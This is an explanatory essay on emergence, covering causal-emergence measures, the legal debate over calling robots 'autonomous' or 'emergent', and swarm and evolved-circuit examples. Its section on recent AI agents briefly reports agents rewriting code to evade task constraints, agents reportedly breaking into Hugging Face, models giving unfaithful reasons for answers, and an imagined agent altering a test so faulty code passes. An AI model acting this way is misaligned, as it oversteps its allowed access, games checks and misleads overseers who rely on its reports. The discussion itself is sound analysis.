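Averaged over the four settings, each next state has a probability of 1/4. Setting the system to state 1 only rules out state 4 as the next state, so it gives log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. Setting it to state 4 determines which of the four equally likely states comes next, so it gives 2 bits. The average is (3 × 0.415 + 2) / 4, or about 0.81 bits.

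States 1, 2 and 3 can be merged into a single state A, with the remaining state called B. A then always leads to A, and B to B. Setting the system to A and B equally often gives exactly 1 bit each time, so the average is 1 bit. The shorter description scores 0.19 bits higher, a gain Hoel calls causal emergence.

He compares the merged description to a code that protects a message from noise. Suppose someone uses the system to send a message by choosing a state and letting the receiver see the next one. Four states could carry 2 bits at a time, but the receiver couldn't tell which of the first three the sender had chosen. With only A and B, the message takes twice as many steps but arrives without errors.

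The effect doesn't require randomness. Hoel also describes a deterministic network of six logic gates in which different states often lead to the same next state. The detailed description scores 2.43 bits, and the best summary scores 3 bits.

### Where the extra information comes from

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson attributes the gain to two conflicting assumptions. The detailed calculation treats the four small states as equally likely, while the merged calculation treats the merged states A and B as equally likely. If the four small states are equally likely, the system starts in A three quarters of the time. With weights of 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B, the merged description scores 0.81 bits, the same as the detailed one.

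Conversely, giving A and B equal weight amounts to giving the first three states 1/6 each and the fourth 1/2. With those weights, the detailed description also scores 1 bit. When the assumptions match, the summary can never carry more information than the details, because anyone who knows the details can work out the summary.

Hoel had anticipated part of this in 2016, arguing that nature might feed a system a regular pattern of inputs that suits the summary. Aaronson answers that nature could equally supply many other patterns. In a later explainer, *A primer on causal emergence*, Hoel says that Aaronson misunderstood the theory and stresses that causal influence differs from prediction. For example, swimwear sales in June may predict air-conditioner sales in July without causing them.

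His best argument is that someone testing whether a switch controls a lamp would try "on" and "off" equally often, rather than weighting the two positions by how many arrangements of atoms correspond to each. This is a good reason to use equal weights at the level of the switch. But it doesn't answer Aaronson's narrower point, because the extra 0.19 bits still come from running a different experiment, not from anything the detailed description leaves out.

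Other critics object to which states the method merges. Hoel's method can merge states that behave differently and then average their effects. Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, argue that this produces ambiguous interventions. Total cholesterol, for example, combines two kinds of cholesterol that may affect the heart differently, so raising the total has no definite effect until one says which kind has gone up. Eberhardt and Lee also show that summarising a system and then following it for two steps can give a different result from following it first and then summarising, so the summary depends partly on how often the system is measured.

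In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, Dewhurst (2020) accepts that a summary can be more informative to an investigator, but concludes that this is only epistemic emergence, which concerns knowledge.

### Hoel's revision

Hoel, in *Now published*, concedes that "holes and flaws existed" in the original mathematics. His new version, which Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, sets out in full, no longer relies on effective information. It starts from two simpler quantities:

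- The sufficiency of a cause is the probability that the effect follows it.
- The necessity of a cause is 1 minus the probability that the effect would occur if the system had been in some other state.

The score is the average sufficiency plus the average necessity, minus 1. Applied to the four-state system, with equal weights at each level, it gives these results:

| Description | Average sufficiency | Average necessity | Score |
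|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate states | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.333 |
| States 1 and 2 merged | 0.704 | 0.815 | 0.519 |
| States 1, 2 and 3 merged | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the original theory, only the best level counted. The revised theory measures what each level adds, which in this example is 0.185 for merging two states and 0.481 for including the third. Hoel calls the spread of these gains across levels emergent complexity. It is low when one level contributes nearly all of the gain.

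The new score also avoids the mismatch that Aaronson found. If A has a weight of 3/4 and B a weight of 1/4, the fully merged description still scores 1. Hoel gives another example with eight states in two equal groups, where each state leads at random to any member of its own group. The detailed and merged descriptions both have 1 bit of effective information, so there is no emergence under the old theory. This is expected if Aaronson is right, because the two sets of weights already match when the groups are equal in size. Under the revised theory, however, there is a gain.

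But the merged description scores higher because its prediction is less specific. It predicts the next group with certainty, whereas the detailed description has to specify the next state. In the four-state system, with matching weights, both still carry 0.81 bits. The revision therefore measures how reliable a cause is at each level. A reductionist can accept every number in the table and still deny that greater reliability amounts to extra causal power.

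Hoel accepts that the gain disappears if every state leads with certainty to a different next state. If the basic laws of physics work this way, a complete description of the universe would contain no causal emergence. He replies that such a description would leave nobody outside the system to intervene in it, so the idea of a cause would lose its meaning anyway.

Finding the right summary is difficult in practice because the number of ways to group a system's states grows quickly, from 15 for four states to 115,975 for ten. Researchers therefore use approximations. Zhang and colleagues, for example, estimate the available gain from how close the system is to being reversible, without searching every grouping.

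### Other measures

*Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2022) reviews a rival approach that compares a summary with the individual parts. On this approach, a feature is causally emergent if it predicts the future in a way that no single part does. Suppose someone keeps turning over two coins at random, but always keeps a matching pair matching and a mismatched pair mismatched. Neither coin alone can be used to predict whether the next pair will match, but the present pair can. Aaronson's objection doesn't apply, because nobody claims that the match carries more information than both coins together.

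Hoel objects that this approach depends on which data are collected. In a ring of components that each copy their neighbour, for example, the measured information depends on how varied the starting states were, even though each component completely determines the next one's state.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, report that Renzo Comolatti and Hoel also found causal emergence with other measures of causation, from fields as different as philosophy and genetics. Hoel himself says these measures all combine sufficiency and necessity, so they are likely to rise and fall together, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

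Biologists have applied the original theory to real data. *Emergence: from physics to biology, sociology, and computer science* (2025) describes how Brennan Klein and colleagues analysed networks of interacting proteins in more than 1,800 species and found that causal emergence was generally greater in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. They used Hoel's earlier measures, so the doubts about those measures also apply to this finding.

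### When the tests disagree

A gas shows the disagreement most clearly. Suppose a programmer simulates molecules bouncing around in a sealed box, which satisfies the first condition of Ronald and colleagues. L1 covers positions, velocities and collisions, and L2 covers pressure and temperature. The pressure doubles when the absolute temperature doubles. A physicist who knows the program isn't surprised, because she can derive this in a few lines from how hard and how often the molecules hit the walls. The gas fails the surprise test even though it is the standard example of successful coarse-graining.

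Ronald and colleagues had a similar disagreement with the AI researcher Luc Steels about a robot with two behaviours, seeking walls and avoiding obstacles. Together, these behaviours make the robot travel alongside a wall. Steels called this emergent because describing it requires a new category, a constant distance from the wall, that neither behaviour uses. Ronald and colleagues said anyone who knew the two behaviours could easily deduce the result.

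A system can also pass the surprise test but fail the simpler-description test. Ronald and Sipper imagine an engineer who uses artificial evolution to produce a robot that clears rubbish from office floors. The robot picks up 72 per cent of the items, but it follows strange paths that its designer can't explain. The success rate summarises the robot's performance but doesn't predict where it will go next.

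| System | Is an informed observer surprised? | Do a few summary variables predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated gas | No | Yes: pressure, volume and temperature |
| Wall-following robot | No | Largely: its distance from the wall |
| Langton's ant, once on its highway | Yes | Yes: its place in a 104-step cycle |
| Imagined rubbish-collecting robot | Yes | None that its designer knows |

The surprise test concerns whether the people who build a system could have told from its design what it would do. That matters to an engineer deciding how much to test, and it resembles the legal question of foreseeability, although a court asks what a reasonable person would have anticipated. Coarse-graining concerns whether someone can predict the system, and perhaps control it, at some level without following every part. A builder can cope with a surprising system if it has such a level, as Langton's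 ant does once the highway has begun. The rubbish-collecting robot is harder to manage because its designer can't predict its path from either its parts or a summary, and has to watch what it does.

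## Why emergence is not autonomy

The rubbish-collecting robot that Ronald and Sipper imagined needs no steering, and its designer can't explain the paths it takes. These two properties are easy to confuse, and people often use the word "autonomous" for both. Ryan Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, argued that lawyers should call a robot's unexpected problem-solving "emergent" instead. Whether he was right depends partly on what "autonomy" means, and the word has at least three meanings.

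### Three meanings of autonomy

Engineers usually use "autonomy" in an operational sense. ISO's *Robotics* (2021), the field's international standard vocabulary, defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". A machine needs some autonomy to count as a robot. The degree depends on the application, and one can judge it by the quality of the machine's decisions and its independence from people.

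The European Union's AI Act uses "autonomy" in a similar way. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" and that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) require little autonomy. A program that needs a person to type in every input still qualifies if it then produces a result that nobody specified exactly, and only systems that people operate entirely by hand do not. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

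The Act names adaptiveness separately from autonomy because they are different properties. Adaptiveness means learning during use that changes a system's behaviour, so the same input may later produce a different result. The Act's use of "may" makes adaptiveness optional. A spam filter that its maker trained once and then left unchanged has operational autonomy without adaptiveness. Power steering that adjusts to a driver's habits is adaptive, although the driver still controls the car.

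In moral philosophy, autonomy means self-government, or acting on reasons or goals that are one's own. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and the Greeks applied it to cities that made their own laws. The preprint *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, by the medical ethicists Ranisch and Salloch (2026), uses the word in this sense when it describes how patient autonomy replaced medical paternalism in the later twentieth century. It also uses the word in a second sense, calling software autonomous when it works with little or no human intervention. Something can have one kind of autonomy without the other. A patient on a ventilator who refuses an operation governs herself, although she depends on others to keep her breathing. A dishwasher finishes its cycle unaided but has no goals of its own.

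Philosophers of science also describe a higher level as autonomous from a lower one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents emergence as combining this autonomy with dependence. A tornado depends on the dust and debris that compose it, but not on any particular speck, and a meteorologist can understand tornadoes well without knowing any particle physics.

On this account, emergence by definition requires a whole to be autonomous from the details of its parts. This kind of autonomy has no bearing on whether a person controls the system. The claim that emergence is not autonomy therefore concerns operational autonomy and self-government.

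### Four machines

Emergence and operational autonomy vary independently, as a comparison of four machines can show. Here, behaviour is emergent if it shows a pattern or a solution that nobody specified. This definition is narrow because the loosest one would cover every machine, even a lift, whose motor alone can't take anyone to the fifth floor.

| | Some behaviour that nobody specified | Only specified behaviour |
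|---|---|---|
| Works without human intervention | Learning robot working alone | Automatic lift |
| Needs a person to control it | Steered swarm | Remote-controlled crane |

A simple automatic lift keeps going in one direction while there are calls ahead of it, then turns round. If it is going up from floor 3 with calls from floors 2, 5 and 7, it stops at 5 and 7, then comes down to 2. Lifts once needed an operator, and Calo notes that some American laws still require a seat for one. The modern lift needs no operator, but anyone who knows the rule and the calls can list its stops in advance.

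Such a lift would probably fall outside the Act's definition of an AI system because it doesn't infer anything, not because it lacks autonomy. For the same reason, the Act excludes systems that only follow rules written by people to carry out operations automatically.

Suppose a busy building has three of these lifts side by side. They tend to bunch together, because the leading lift loses time stopping for most of the waiting passengers, while the next one has few left to collect and catches up. This pattern is emergent, since no engineer wrote bunching into the rule, but each lift has exactly as much operational autonomy as before.

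The operator of a remote-controlled crane pushes a lever to turn a motor, and the motor stops when she lets go. The load swings on its cable, but it does so like any pendulum, and she allows for it. ISO classes a remotely operated manipulator as a "robotic device", not a full robot. Many machines lie between the crane and the lift. NASA's Mars rover, for example, takes instructions from Earth but will not necessarily carry out one that would send it over a cliff.

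One person could steer a swarm of a hundred small flying robots with a joystick that sets the heading of a few of them, while the rest follow the three rules of Reynolds's simulated birds. The swarm would part around a tower and close up behind it, although neither the operator's commands nor the rules include parting. If the operator put down the joystick, the swarm would drift and never reach its destination.

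Operational autonomy has to be judged task by task. Each robot keeps its distance from the others without help, but the swarm has very little autonomy in reaching the destination. Ordinary traffic is a clearer example of emergence without autonomy, because a person controls every car. On a crowded road, one driver brakes slightly, the driver behind brakes a little harder, and a jam that nobody intended forms and travels backwards along the road.

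The learning robot shows both emergent behaviour and operational autonomy. Calo cites one that learned to flip pancakes by evaluating its own attempts. Once someone has set the goal, such a robot can practise alone, and nobody specifies the exact movement it settles on. If its owner then switches off the learning, the robot stops adapting but still works unaided, using a movement that nobody specified. Adaptiveness is therefore separate from both emergence and operational autonomy.

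Autonomy and emergence call for different precautions. When a machine works unaided, someone must be able to notice trouble and step in, and the European Commission treats the level of autonomy as an important consideration when a provider plans human oversight. Emergent behaviour calls for the more rigorous testing that Ronald and Sipper recommended, because a supervisor who can stop the machine offers little protection against a fault that nobody would recognise in time.

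### Calo's argument for the word

Calo asked which features of robots would unsettle the law, as the internet had in the 1990s. He treats robots as systems that sense the world, process what they sense and act on the world. He names three qualities that set them apart: they have bodies, people respond to them socially, and their behaviour is emergent. By emergence he means "unpredictably useful behavior", which he calls a kind of gold standard among many roboticists.

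He gives his reasons for avoiding "autonomy" in only a few lines. Together with the rest of the article, they amount to this argument:

1. The word "autonomy" suggests that a robot decides to act as it does.
2. Robots of the time had nothing like intent.
3. The law attaches consequences to intent, so a word that wrongly implies intent can mislead.
4. What creates the new legal problem is useful behaviour that nobody predicted, and "emergence" names this without implying a mind.

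One of his cases is a Twitter account created by the American television host Stephen Colbert. A program inserted the names of Fox News personalities into lines from film reviews, and it could produce a sentence that would be defamatory if a person had written it. No person chose the sentence, and the program had no intention of insulting anyone. A court would have to either hold someone responsible for a result they did not specifically intend or leave the victim without a remedy. Calling the program autonomous would only suggest, falsely, that it had chosen its target.

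### How Calo departs from Johnson

Calo credits the idea to Johnson but changes it, summarizing the essence of emergence as the coupling of complexity and usefulness. Johnson's own definition doesn't include usefulness, which he required only of adaptive systems. It doesn't include surprise either. A biologist who has watched ants for thirty years expects them to form a trail, and the trail is still emergent in Johnson's sense.

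The bigger change is that most of Calo's robots are single machines with a goal, although he mentions ants as a common example. He describes a robotic butler from Carnegie Mellon University and Intel that appeared to try several ways of separating an Oreo. He also cites a program called the Creativity Machine, from which Gillette reportedly got a patentable improvement in toothbrushes. Neither example involves a crowd of simple agents responding to their neighbours.

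| | Johnson | Calo |
|---|---|---|
| What produces the behaviour | Usually many parts following local rules | Often one machine that learns or searches |
| Must it be useful? | Only if it is to count as adaptive | Yes, according to his definition |
| Must it be unpredictable? | No | Yes |
| Typical example | An ant colony | A robot that finds its own way to do a task |

Calo's definition would cover any machine whose solutions were useful and unforeseen, whatever was inside it. One could look for emergence among the many simple units of a neural network, such as Hopfield's, but Calo's argument doesn't depend on them. The closest case in Johnson's book is Tracker, which tended to turn right.

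Calo does mention some cases that fit Johnson better, including swarms of small robots, the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, and a book that an online shop listed for millions of dollars. He attributes the last two to programs reacting to one another. Suppose, for example, that one seller's program sets its price at 1.27 times a rival's, while the rival's program sets its price at 0.998 times the first seller's. Each round multiplies the price by about 1.267, so a $50 book passes a million dollars after 42 rounds. Each rule is sensible by itself, and neither program learns anything. The price increase comes entirely from positive feedback between them and is of no use to either seller.

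The runaway price fits Johnson's definition of emergence, but it isn't "unpredictably useful", as Calo's definition requires. The biscuit-opening robot fits Calo's definition but involves no interacting crowd. Calo mostly uses "emergence" to mean unforeseen solutions. Such solutions deserve a name, but research on ants doesn't explain them. Feedback among ants explains a trail, whereas explaining a robot's solution requires looking at its goal, how it learns and the situations in which it practised.

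### Testing the premises

Calo is right about what many people take "autonomy" to mean, but neither ISO's definition nor the Commission's explanation requires a machine to have reasons of its own. Still, the everyday and technical meanings are easily confused. Even ISO's note on measuring autonomy refers to the quality of "decision-making", and Ranisch and Salloch at one point put "autonomous" in quotation marks and offer "highly automatic" as an alternative.

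Replacing "autonomous" with "emergent" removes information. A court dealing with a driverless car needs to know whether anyone was supposed to be driving, and the word "emergent" doesn't convey that. The car might also have followed its programmed rules exactly. Keeping both words and specifying the kind of autonomy would be clearer.

Criminal courts do usually ask about a defendant's state of mind, and contract law does depend on agreement. Calo uses the example of a warehouse to show that a court's questions also depend on whether a person or an object caused the harm. If a barrel rolls out of the window and hits someone, the court looks at the owner's safety practices. If a man jumps out of the window, the court asks whether he was acting as an employee. Describing a robot as something that decides could therefore lead a court to ask the wrong question.

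But in most of Calo's cases, the intent that matters is that of the person who built or used the robot. Lawmakers can also write rules that don't depend on the machine's state of mind. In 2003 the commission behind the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law for American trade, added a definition of "electronic agents" that covered programs a person uses to start or answer a transaction without reviewing each step. The definition used operational autonomy as its only criterion and did not mention intent. The commission withdrew it in 2011 because states and industry opposed it.

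The word "useful" in Calo's definition is a problem for the last premise, that "emergence" names what matters. Calo imagines a robot that completes a cleaning or delivery job in an unexpected way and severely injures someone in the process. Taken literally, his definition covers this case only because the robot completed the job. If it had caused the same injury but failed at the job, its behaviour would not be emergent, although the victim's position would be the same. In his introduction, he writes more broadly that emergent behaviour can be useful or unfortunate, and his legal argument depends on this broader version.

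The word "emergent" may also make a designed product sound like a natural event. Philosophers and scientists apply it to ant colonies and tornadoes, and nobody is to blame for a tornado. A manufacturer could call an injury emergent to suggest that it simply happened. In *The Path of Robotics Law*, the Yale law professor Jack Balkin (2015) predicts that people will play down emergence when a system produces something they can profit from, and stress it when the system causes harm.

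Calo's phrase "unpredictability by design" is a good answer to a manufacturer who says the robot's movement was unforeseen. Somebody chose the robot's goal, decided how much to test it and put it where people could get hurt. Nobody foresaw the particular movement, but the company chose to sell a machine that finds its own movements. Calling the robot "autonomous" gives the manufacturer a different excuse by shifting attention from the company to the robot. Describing the behaviour as "emergent" or the robot as "autonomous" does not establish who should pay for any harm.

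### Balkin on "essential qualities"

Balkin agrees with Calo that "emergence" is more helpful than "autonomy", at least at that point in history, because "autonomy" raises hard questions about the status of artificial intelligence. His own further reason is that many people write and alter a robot's software, in layers, and the robot may download updates without its owner knowing. This makes the robot's behaviour harder to predict but does not make the robot more autonomous.

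Balkin gives the word a wider meaning than Calo does. It covers a bug that arises from the combination of several people's changes, which is unpredictable but doesn't solve anything. The wider meaning helps in deciding who is responsible, because an injured person doesn't care whether the cause was a clever shortcut or a faulty update. It is less useful for understanding the machine, because it groups together things with quite different causes.

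Balkin disagrees with Calo's description of emergence as an "essential quality" of robots. He argues that a technology's important features depend on how people use it, which changes over time. Around 1985, people might have said that the essential feature of a mobile phone was making calls away from home, but by 2015 they used it mainly for other things. Similarly, lawyers care about emergent behaviour because existing law has no easy answer to the injuries it causes. Balkin thinks they would not find the behaviour especially distinctive if the law could easily deal with those injuries.

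This disagreement is partly about wording, since Calo also says that the experiences a technology makes possible are what matter, not its exact architecture. But Balkin's objection is persuasive about emergence. A factory arm that repeats one weld all day is a robot by ISO's definition, and its owner would not want it to do anything unforeseen. Calo himself writes that robots show "increasingly" emergent behaviour and that researchers aim for it. That describes a trend among robots, which is a weaker claim than that emergence is essential to them.

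### Treating software as if it had intent

One way to avoid the question of what machines really intend is to treat them as if they had intentions, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. To predict a chess program's next move, a player assumes that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, then asks what it should do. She doesn't need to trace its code, and the method works whether or not the program has a mind.

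Samir Chopra and Laurence White applied this idea to law in their 2011 book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*. Calo describes the book as essentially treating software as though it has intent, whether or not it does. He objects that this sometimes serves the law's purposes and sometimes defeats them, and that Chopra and White offer no theory for telling the two cases apart.

Treating a program as if it had intentions has different effects in different cases. If a shopping program orders a hundred chairs, it may help to treat the program as having meant to buy them, because the seller can then rely on the order. But if a program publishes a false accusation, treating the program as the one with the intent might let the person who set it running escape responsibility.

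This is a fair criticism of a general rule, but it doesn't show that the stance is mistaken. It also applies to Calo, who suggests that the law might treat a robot as more like a person when working out damages, but not in the law of the sea. Following that suggestion would require the same missing theory.

Balkin proposes that courts might attribute a guilty state of mind to a robot as a legal fiction, so that they can apply existing rules to its owner, operator or designer. The fiction is justified if it helps courts hold the responsible people liable, and nobody has to believe that the robot had that state of mind.

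### Do the agents of 2025 and 2026 have intent?

Calo limited his claim about intent to the robots of his day. The AI agents of 2025 and 2026 are a harder case. These agents are programs, usually built around a language model, that pursue a goal by using tools such as a web browser. They can state the goal in words, divide it into steps, work on them for hours and change the plan when a step fails. Ranisch and Salloch describe networks of agents that divide a task among themselves, record what they have done and refine their strategies by evaluating past decisions. They also mention reported cases in which agents rewrote code to get around a task's constraints.

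Whether this counts as intent depends on what intent requires. On the standard account that Ranisch and Salloch outline, an agent is something that can act intentionally, and philosophers often explain intentional action by mental states. For example, someone walks to the kitchen because she wants tea and believes the kettle is there. If wanting and believing require consciousness, a written plan doesn't prove intent, because a program might produce one without being conscious.

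Other philosophers consider the appeal to mental states a weakness, especially for things that are not alive, and look at observable behaviour instead. Leonard Dung replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an agent with a profile of its goal-directedness, efficacy, planning, intentionality and autonomy. By autonomy he means working without outside intervention. On this account, a system can be strong in planning even if its intentionality is in doubt.

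Today's AI agents partly fit a respectable theory of intention. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that to intend something is to have settled on a plan. A person with a settled plan looks for the means to carry it out, rules out conflicting actions, and keeps to the plan unless she has reason to reconsider. An AI agent that is repairing a faulty program often behaves this way. When one repair fails it tries another, and it may reject a change that would undo its earlier work. People can predict its next step well from its goal, but nobody could do so by following the billions of numbers inside the model. Investigators also describe agents in terms of motives. The research organisation METR, for example, described what seemed to have motivated OpenAI's agents when they broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

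An agent's statements about its goals are weaker evidence than its actions. Language models learn from human writing, in which people often explain their aims, so a model could produce such explanations even if they don't describe what drives its behaviour. In 2023 Miles Turpin and his colleagues gave models sets of example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on the next question, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. This shows that stated reasons can be unreliable, but it doesn't rule out intent, because people also misreport why they acted.

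Another objection is that an agent's goal comes from its user. That is a good reason to deny that the agent governs itself, but it doesn't rule out intent. An employee who books a flight for her manager intends to book it, although the trip was not her idea. An agent could therefore have something like intent, and a great deal of operational autonomy, without governing itself.

The premise that machines have nothing like intent is much weaker than it was in 2015. If intent means settling on a goal and organising one's actions around it, the premise is probably false of the most capable agents while they are working on a task. Nobody has shown that it is false if intent requires consciousness, and there is no agreed test that could show this.

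This also weakens Calo's reason for preferring "emergence". When an agent rewrites code to avoid a constraint, its developers may not have foreseen this, so the behaviour is still emergent in his sense. But if the agent wrote out a plan beforehand, calling the behaviour emergent leaves out the important fact that a supervisor could have read the plan and stopped the agent. Ants form a trail without any plan that a supervisor could read.

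The AI Act has more neutral terms for such cases. The European Commission distinguishes a system's objectives from its intended purpose, the use its provider has in mind. Objectives may be explicit, as when a developer writes a score into the program, or implicit, in which case one can deduce them from the system's behaviour. Suppose a provider sells an agent for writing reliable software, and the agent alters a test so that its faulty code passes. Its behaviour suggests that its objective was to pass the test, while its intended purpose was to write software that works. An investigator can describe that mismatch and look for its cause in the training without first deciding whether the agent meant to cheat.

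## Robots and programs that find solutions nobody wrote

Machines can find solutions that nobody wrote into them in several ways. Simple parts can produce a solution by responding to one another and to their surroundings. A program can evolve one by copying and altering candidates and keeping those that score best, or learn one by adjusting itself after each success or failure. Systems often combine these methods, but it matters which one produced a given solution, because a fault in how the parts interact needs a different remedy from a fault in the scoring.

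### Interaction: a heap of pucks

In 1994 Beckers, Holland and Deneubourg, in *From Local Actions to Global Tasks*, described robots that gather scattered objects into a single heap. (This is the roboticist Owen Holland, not the John Holland of the genetic algorithm.) They set out 81 pucks, each 4 cm across, on a regular grid in a square arena with sides of 2.5 metres. Each robot had a gripper for pushing pucks, two infrared sensors for noticing obstacles, and a switch that closed when it was pushing three pucks or more. Its program contained only this:

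- Drive straight ahead until a sensor or the switch responds.
- At a wall or another robot, turn away through a random angle and keep any pucks.
- When pushing three or more pucks, back up for a second, which leaves the pucks behind, then turn through a random angle.

The robots didn't communicate or know where they were, and they couldn't tell three pucks from thirty. Within about ten minutes most of the pucks lay in small clusters. Some clusters then grew as others shrank, and eventually all 81 pucks were in one. Beckers and colleagues had expected to refine the rule until it worked, and they report some surprise that it produced a single cluster.

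Whether a robot adds pucks to a cluster or removes them depends on the angle at which it hits. A robot that drives straight in meets enough pucks to close its switch, so it backs off and leaves whatever it was carrying. To take pucks away, it has to clip the edge, picking up one or two and driving on. The chance that a random path runs into a cluster is proportional to the cluster's radius, which grows as the square root of the number of pucks. A cluster of 36 is twice as wide as a cluster of nine, so a robot carrying two pucks is twice as likely to hit it and leave them there. As a cluster grows, the strip along its edge where a robot can clip off a puck also gets slightly narrower. Large clusters therefore gain more pucks and lose fewer, and since the number of pucks is fixed, one cluster ends up with all of them.

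This is the same positive feedback that builds an ant trail, with pucks in place of scent. A single robot also finishes the job, because the heap grows through interactions between robots and pucks, and one robot can respond to the results of its own earlier actions.

The number of robots affects the speed. Over three runs at each group size, the average time fell as the group grew from one robot to three, then rose with four and five. Two robots that meet spend about four seconds getting out of each other's way, and they may break up a cluster if they meet beside one. In a 20-minute count, a fourth robot added just over 100 meetings, which took up more than 13 minutes of working time, so its 20 minutes added less than 7 minutes of work. Three runs per size is too few to be sure that three robots is the best number, but the count of meetings makes a limit of roughly that size believable,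 even though no robot's program contains one.

Beckers and colleagues also found that they could choose where the heap formed by putting a large saucer in the arena. Three robots gathered the pucks around it in 126 minutes. When they tried a plate and a saucer together, the plate ended up on top of a cluster containing most of the pucks, and the robots were slowly pushing the saucer towards it. Beckers and colleagues took this as a reason to experiment with real robots, since a simulation would have included neither event.

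### A thousand robots with a picture

Twenty years later Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal of Harvard University ran a swarm of 1,024 small robots called Kilobots. A Kilobot moves by vibrating and exchanges infrared messages with others up to 10 cm away. It can estimate the distance to a neighbour but not the direction. All the robots had the same program, which included a picture of the shape they were to form.

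The experimenters placed four seed robots beside the tightly packed crowd to mark where the shape should begin. Robots on the outside of the crowd then followed its edge until they reached the seeds. Each robot calculated its coordinates from its distances to at least three stationary robots that already had theirs. Once inside the shape, it moved along the robots already in place until it was about to leave the shape or reached one in the same layer. It stopped there and became a reference point for later arrivals. The full swarm formed two shapes without human help, taking about 12 hours for each.

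A thousand Kilobots can form a star and one can't, so this is emergence by the broadest definition, which also covers a marching band. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires that the order in the swarm is "not directly encoded in each individual robot" and that no central controller prescribes it. The Kilobots have no central controller, but they don't meet the first condition because each one carries a picture of the shape.

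As with Manhattan's street grid, it helps to consider each feature separately. The shape isn't emergent in the stricter sense, because Rubenstein and his colleagues planned it and proved that their method would produce it. But nobody planned the traffic jams that formed behind slow robots. Moving robots also accidentally pushed stationary ones, leaving sharp corners in the waiting crowd. The corners caused more collisions, so the crowd wore away in ragged patterns. Nor did anyone plan how the robots packed together, which differed each time about 100 of them formed the same rectangle in ten trials. Idealised mathematical models of swarms had not predicted the jams or the ragged edges.

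Rubenstein saw the picture as a limitation. In National Geographic's *A swarm of a thousand cooperative self organising robots*, he compared his robots with fire ants, which form a bridge when they reach water without anyone giving them an image of one. He called this "a whole other level of intelligence" that roboticists did not yet understand.

### A swarm that builds or digs

A more recent swarm works without a picture. In *Robotectonics*, Giardina, Prasath and Mahadevan (2026) put small wheeled robots on a translucent screen measuring 67 by 56 cm, with 200 loose cylinders around its edge. A camera tracks the robots, and a projector draws a fading trail of light behind each one in place of pheromone. Each robot steers by the difference between the readings of light sensors on its two sides, and carries cylinders with a magnet. In building mode, it picks up a cylinder where the light is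 dim and drops it where it is bright.

A pile starts where several robots trap one another in a bright spot. A robot that turns towards bright light can end up circling in its own trail, much as army ants can circle in a mill until they die. In a fixed gradient of light, the radius of the circle is inversely proportional to the robot's sensitivity. Giardina and colleagues set the sensitivity so that a robot can't trap itself alone but five or more can trap one another. Their combined trails keep the spot bright, which draws in other robots carrying cylinders.

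Two settings control the outcome. The first, C, runs from 0, where a robot wanders at random, to 1, where it only follows light. The second is a brightness threshold for dropping cylinders. Giardina and colleagues ran five experiments at each of five values of C. At 0.25 the robots left scattered clusters, and at 1 they built one large, round pile. Without the threshold, the cylinders ended up more or less anywhere, even when the robots followed the light. With the threshold but no light-following, piles formed very slowly.

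Changing the sign of the other setting, K, reverses the task. The robots then pick up cylinders in bright places and drop them in dim ones, and the same swarm tunnels through a mass of cylinders. Harvard SEAS's *Simple Robots That Collectively Build and Excavate Are Inspired By Ants* suggests uses such as construction in hazardous places and planetary exploration.

Those uses are a long way off. Each robot responds only to the light beneath it, but a central computer tracks every robot and calculates the trails. The researchers also decide when the swarm builds and when it digs. Giardina and colleagues did not test whether one pile is better for any purpose than another, which they name as the next step. Still, nobody told the robots where to put the pile, and the theory explains how the swarm settles on a place.

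### Evolution: a circuit that used its chip

Tracker's virtual ants evolved because their programmers scored each one and bred from the best. Researchers call such a scoring rule a fitness function.

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex applied this method directly to a chip in 1996. He used a field-programmable gate array, whose small logic cells can be rewired by software. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) describes the task as distinguishing a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock or extra components. An engineer would normally use a clock to time each wave. The cells respond in billionths of a second, but one wave of the lower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, so a small circuit without a clock seems unable to measure it.

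In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) describes evolving a circuit in a corner of the chip with 100 cells, configured by 1,800 bits. He started with 50 random configurations. A computer loaded each one into the real chip, played it five bursts of each tone, and scored it by how much its average output differed between the two tones. After a few thousand generations, one circuit separated the tones almost perfectly.

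Most of the 100 cells were unnecessary, since Thompson could fix their outputs at a constant value without any effect. But the circuit worked worse when he fixed the outputs of a few cells that had no connected path to the circuit's output. Those cells must have influenced the others by some physical effect that doesn't appear in the wiring diagram, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

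The circuit also depended on its location on the chip. When Thompson loaded the same settings into a different part of the same chip, the circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent, and it took another hundred generations there to recover. Designers of digital chips work hard to make such differences irrelevant. Thompson scored circuits only on how well they told the tones apart, so they could use any property of the silicon that helped.

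This makes the result impressive but hard to use. A manufacturer wants a circuit that works on every chip and at every likely temperature, but Thompson's score rewarded neither. When he later warmed and cooled the chip, the circuit's response to the tones shifted. The circuit combines the evolutionary and interactive routes. Evolution produced it, but explaining how it works would require the physics of how its cells affect one another.

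### Two creatures from digital evolution

Researchers in this field have exchanged similar stories for years. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked for first-hand accounts, received 90, and published 32. They compare some of the results to a genie granting a wish exactly as it was worded.

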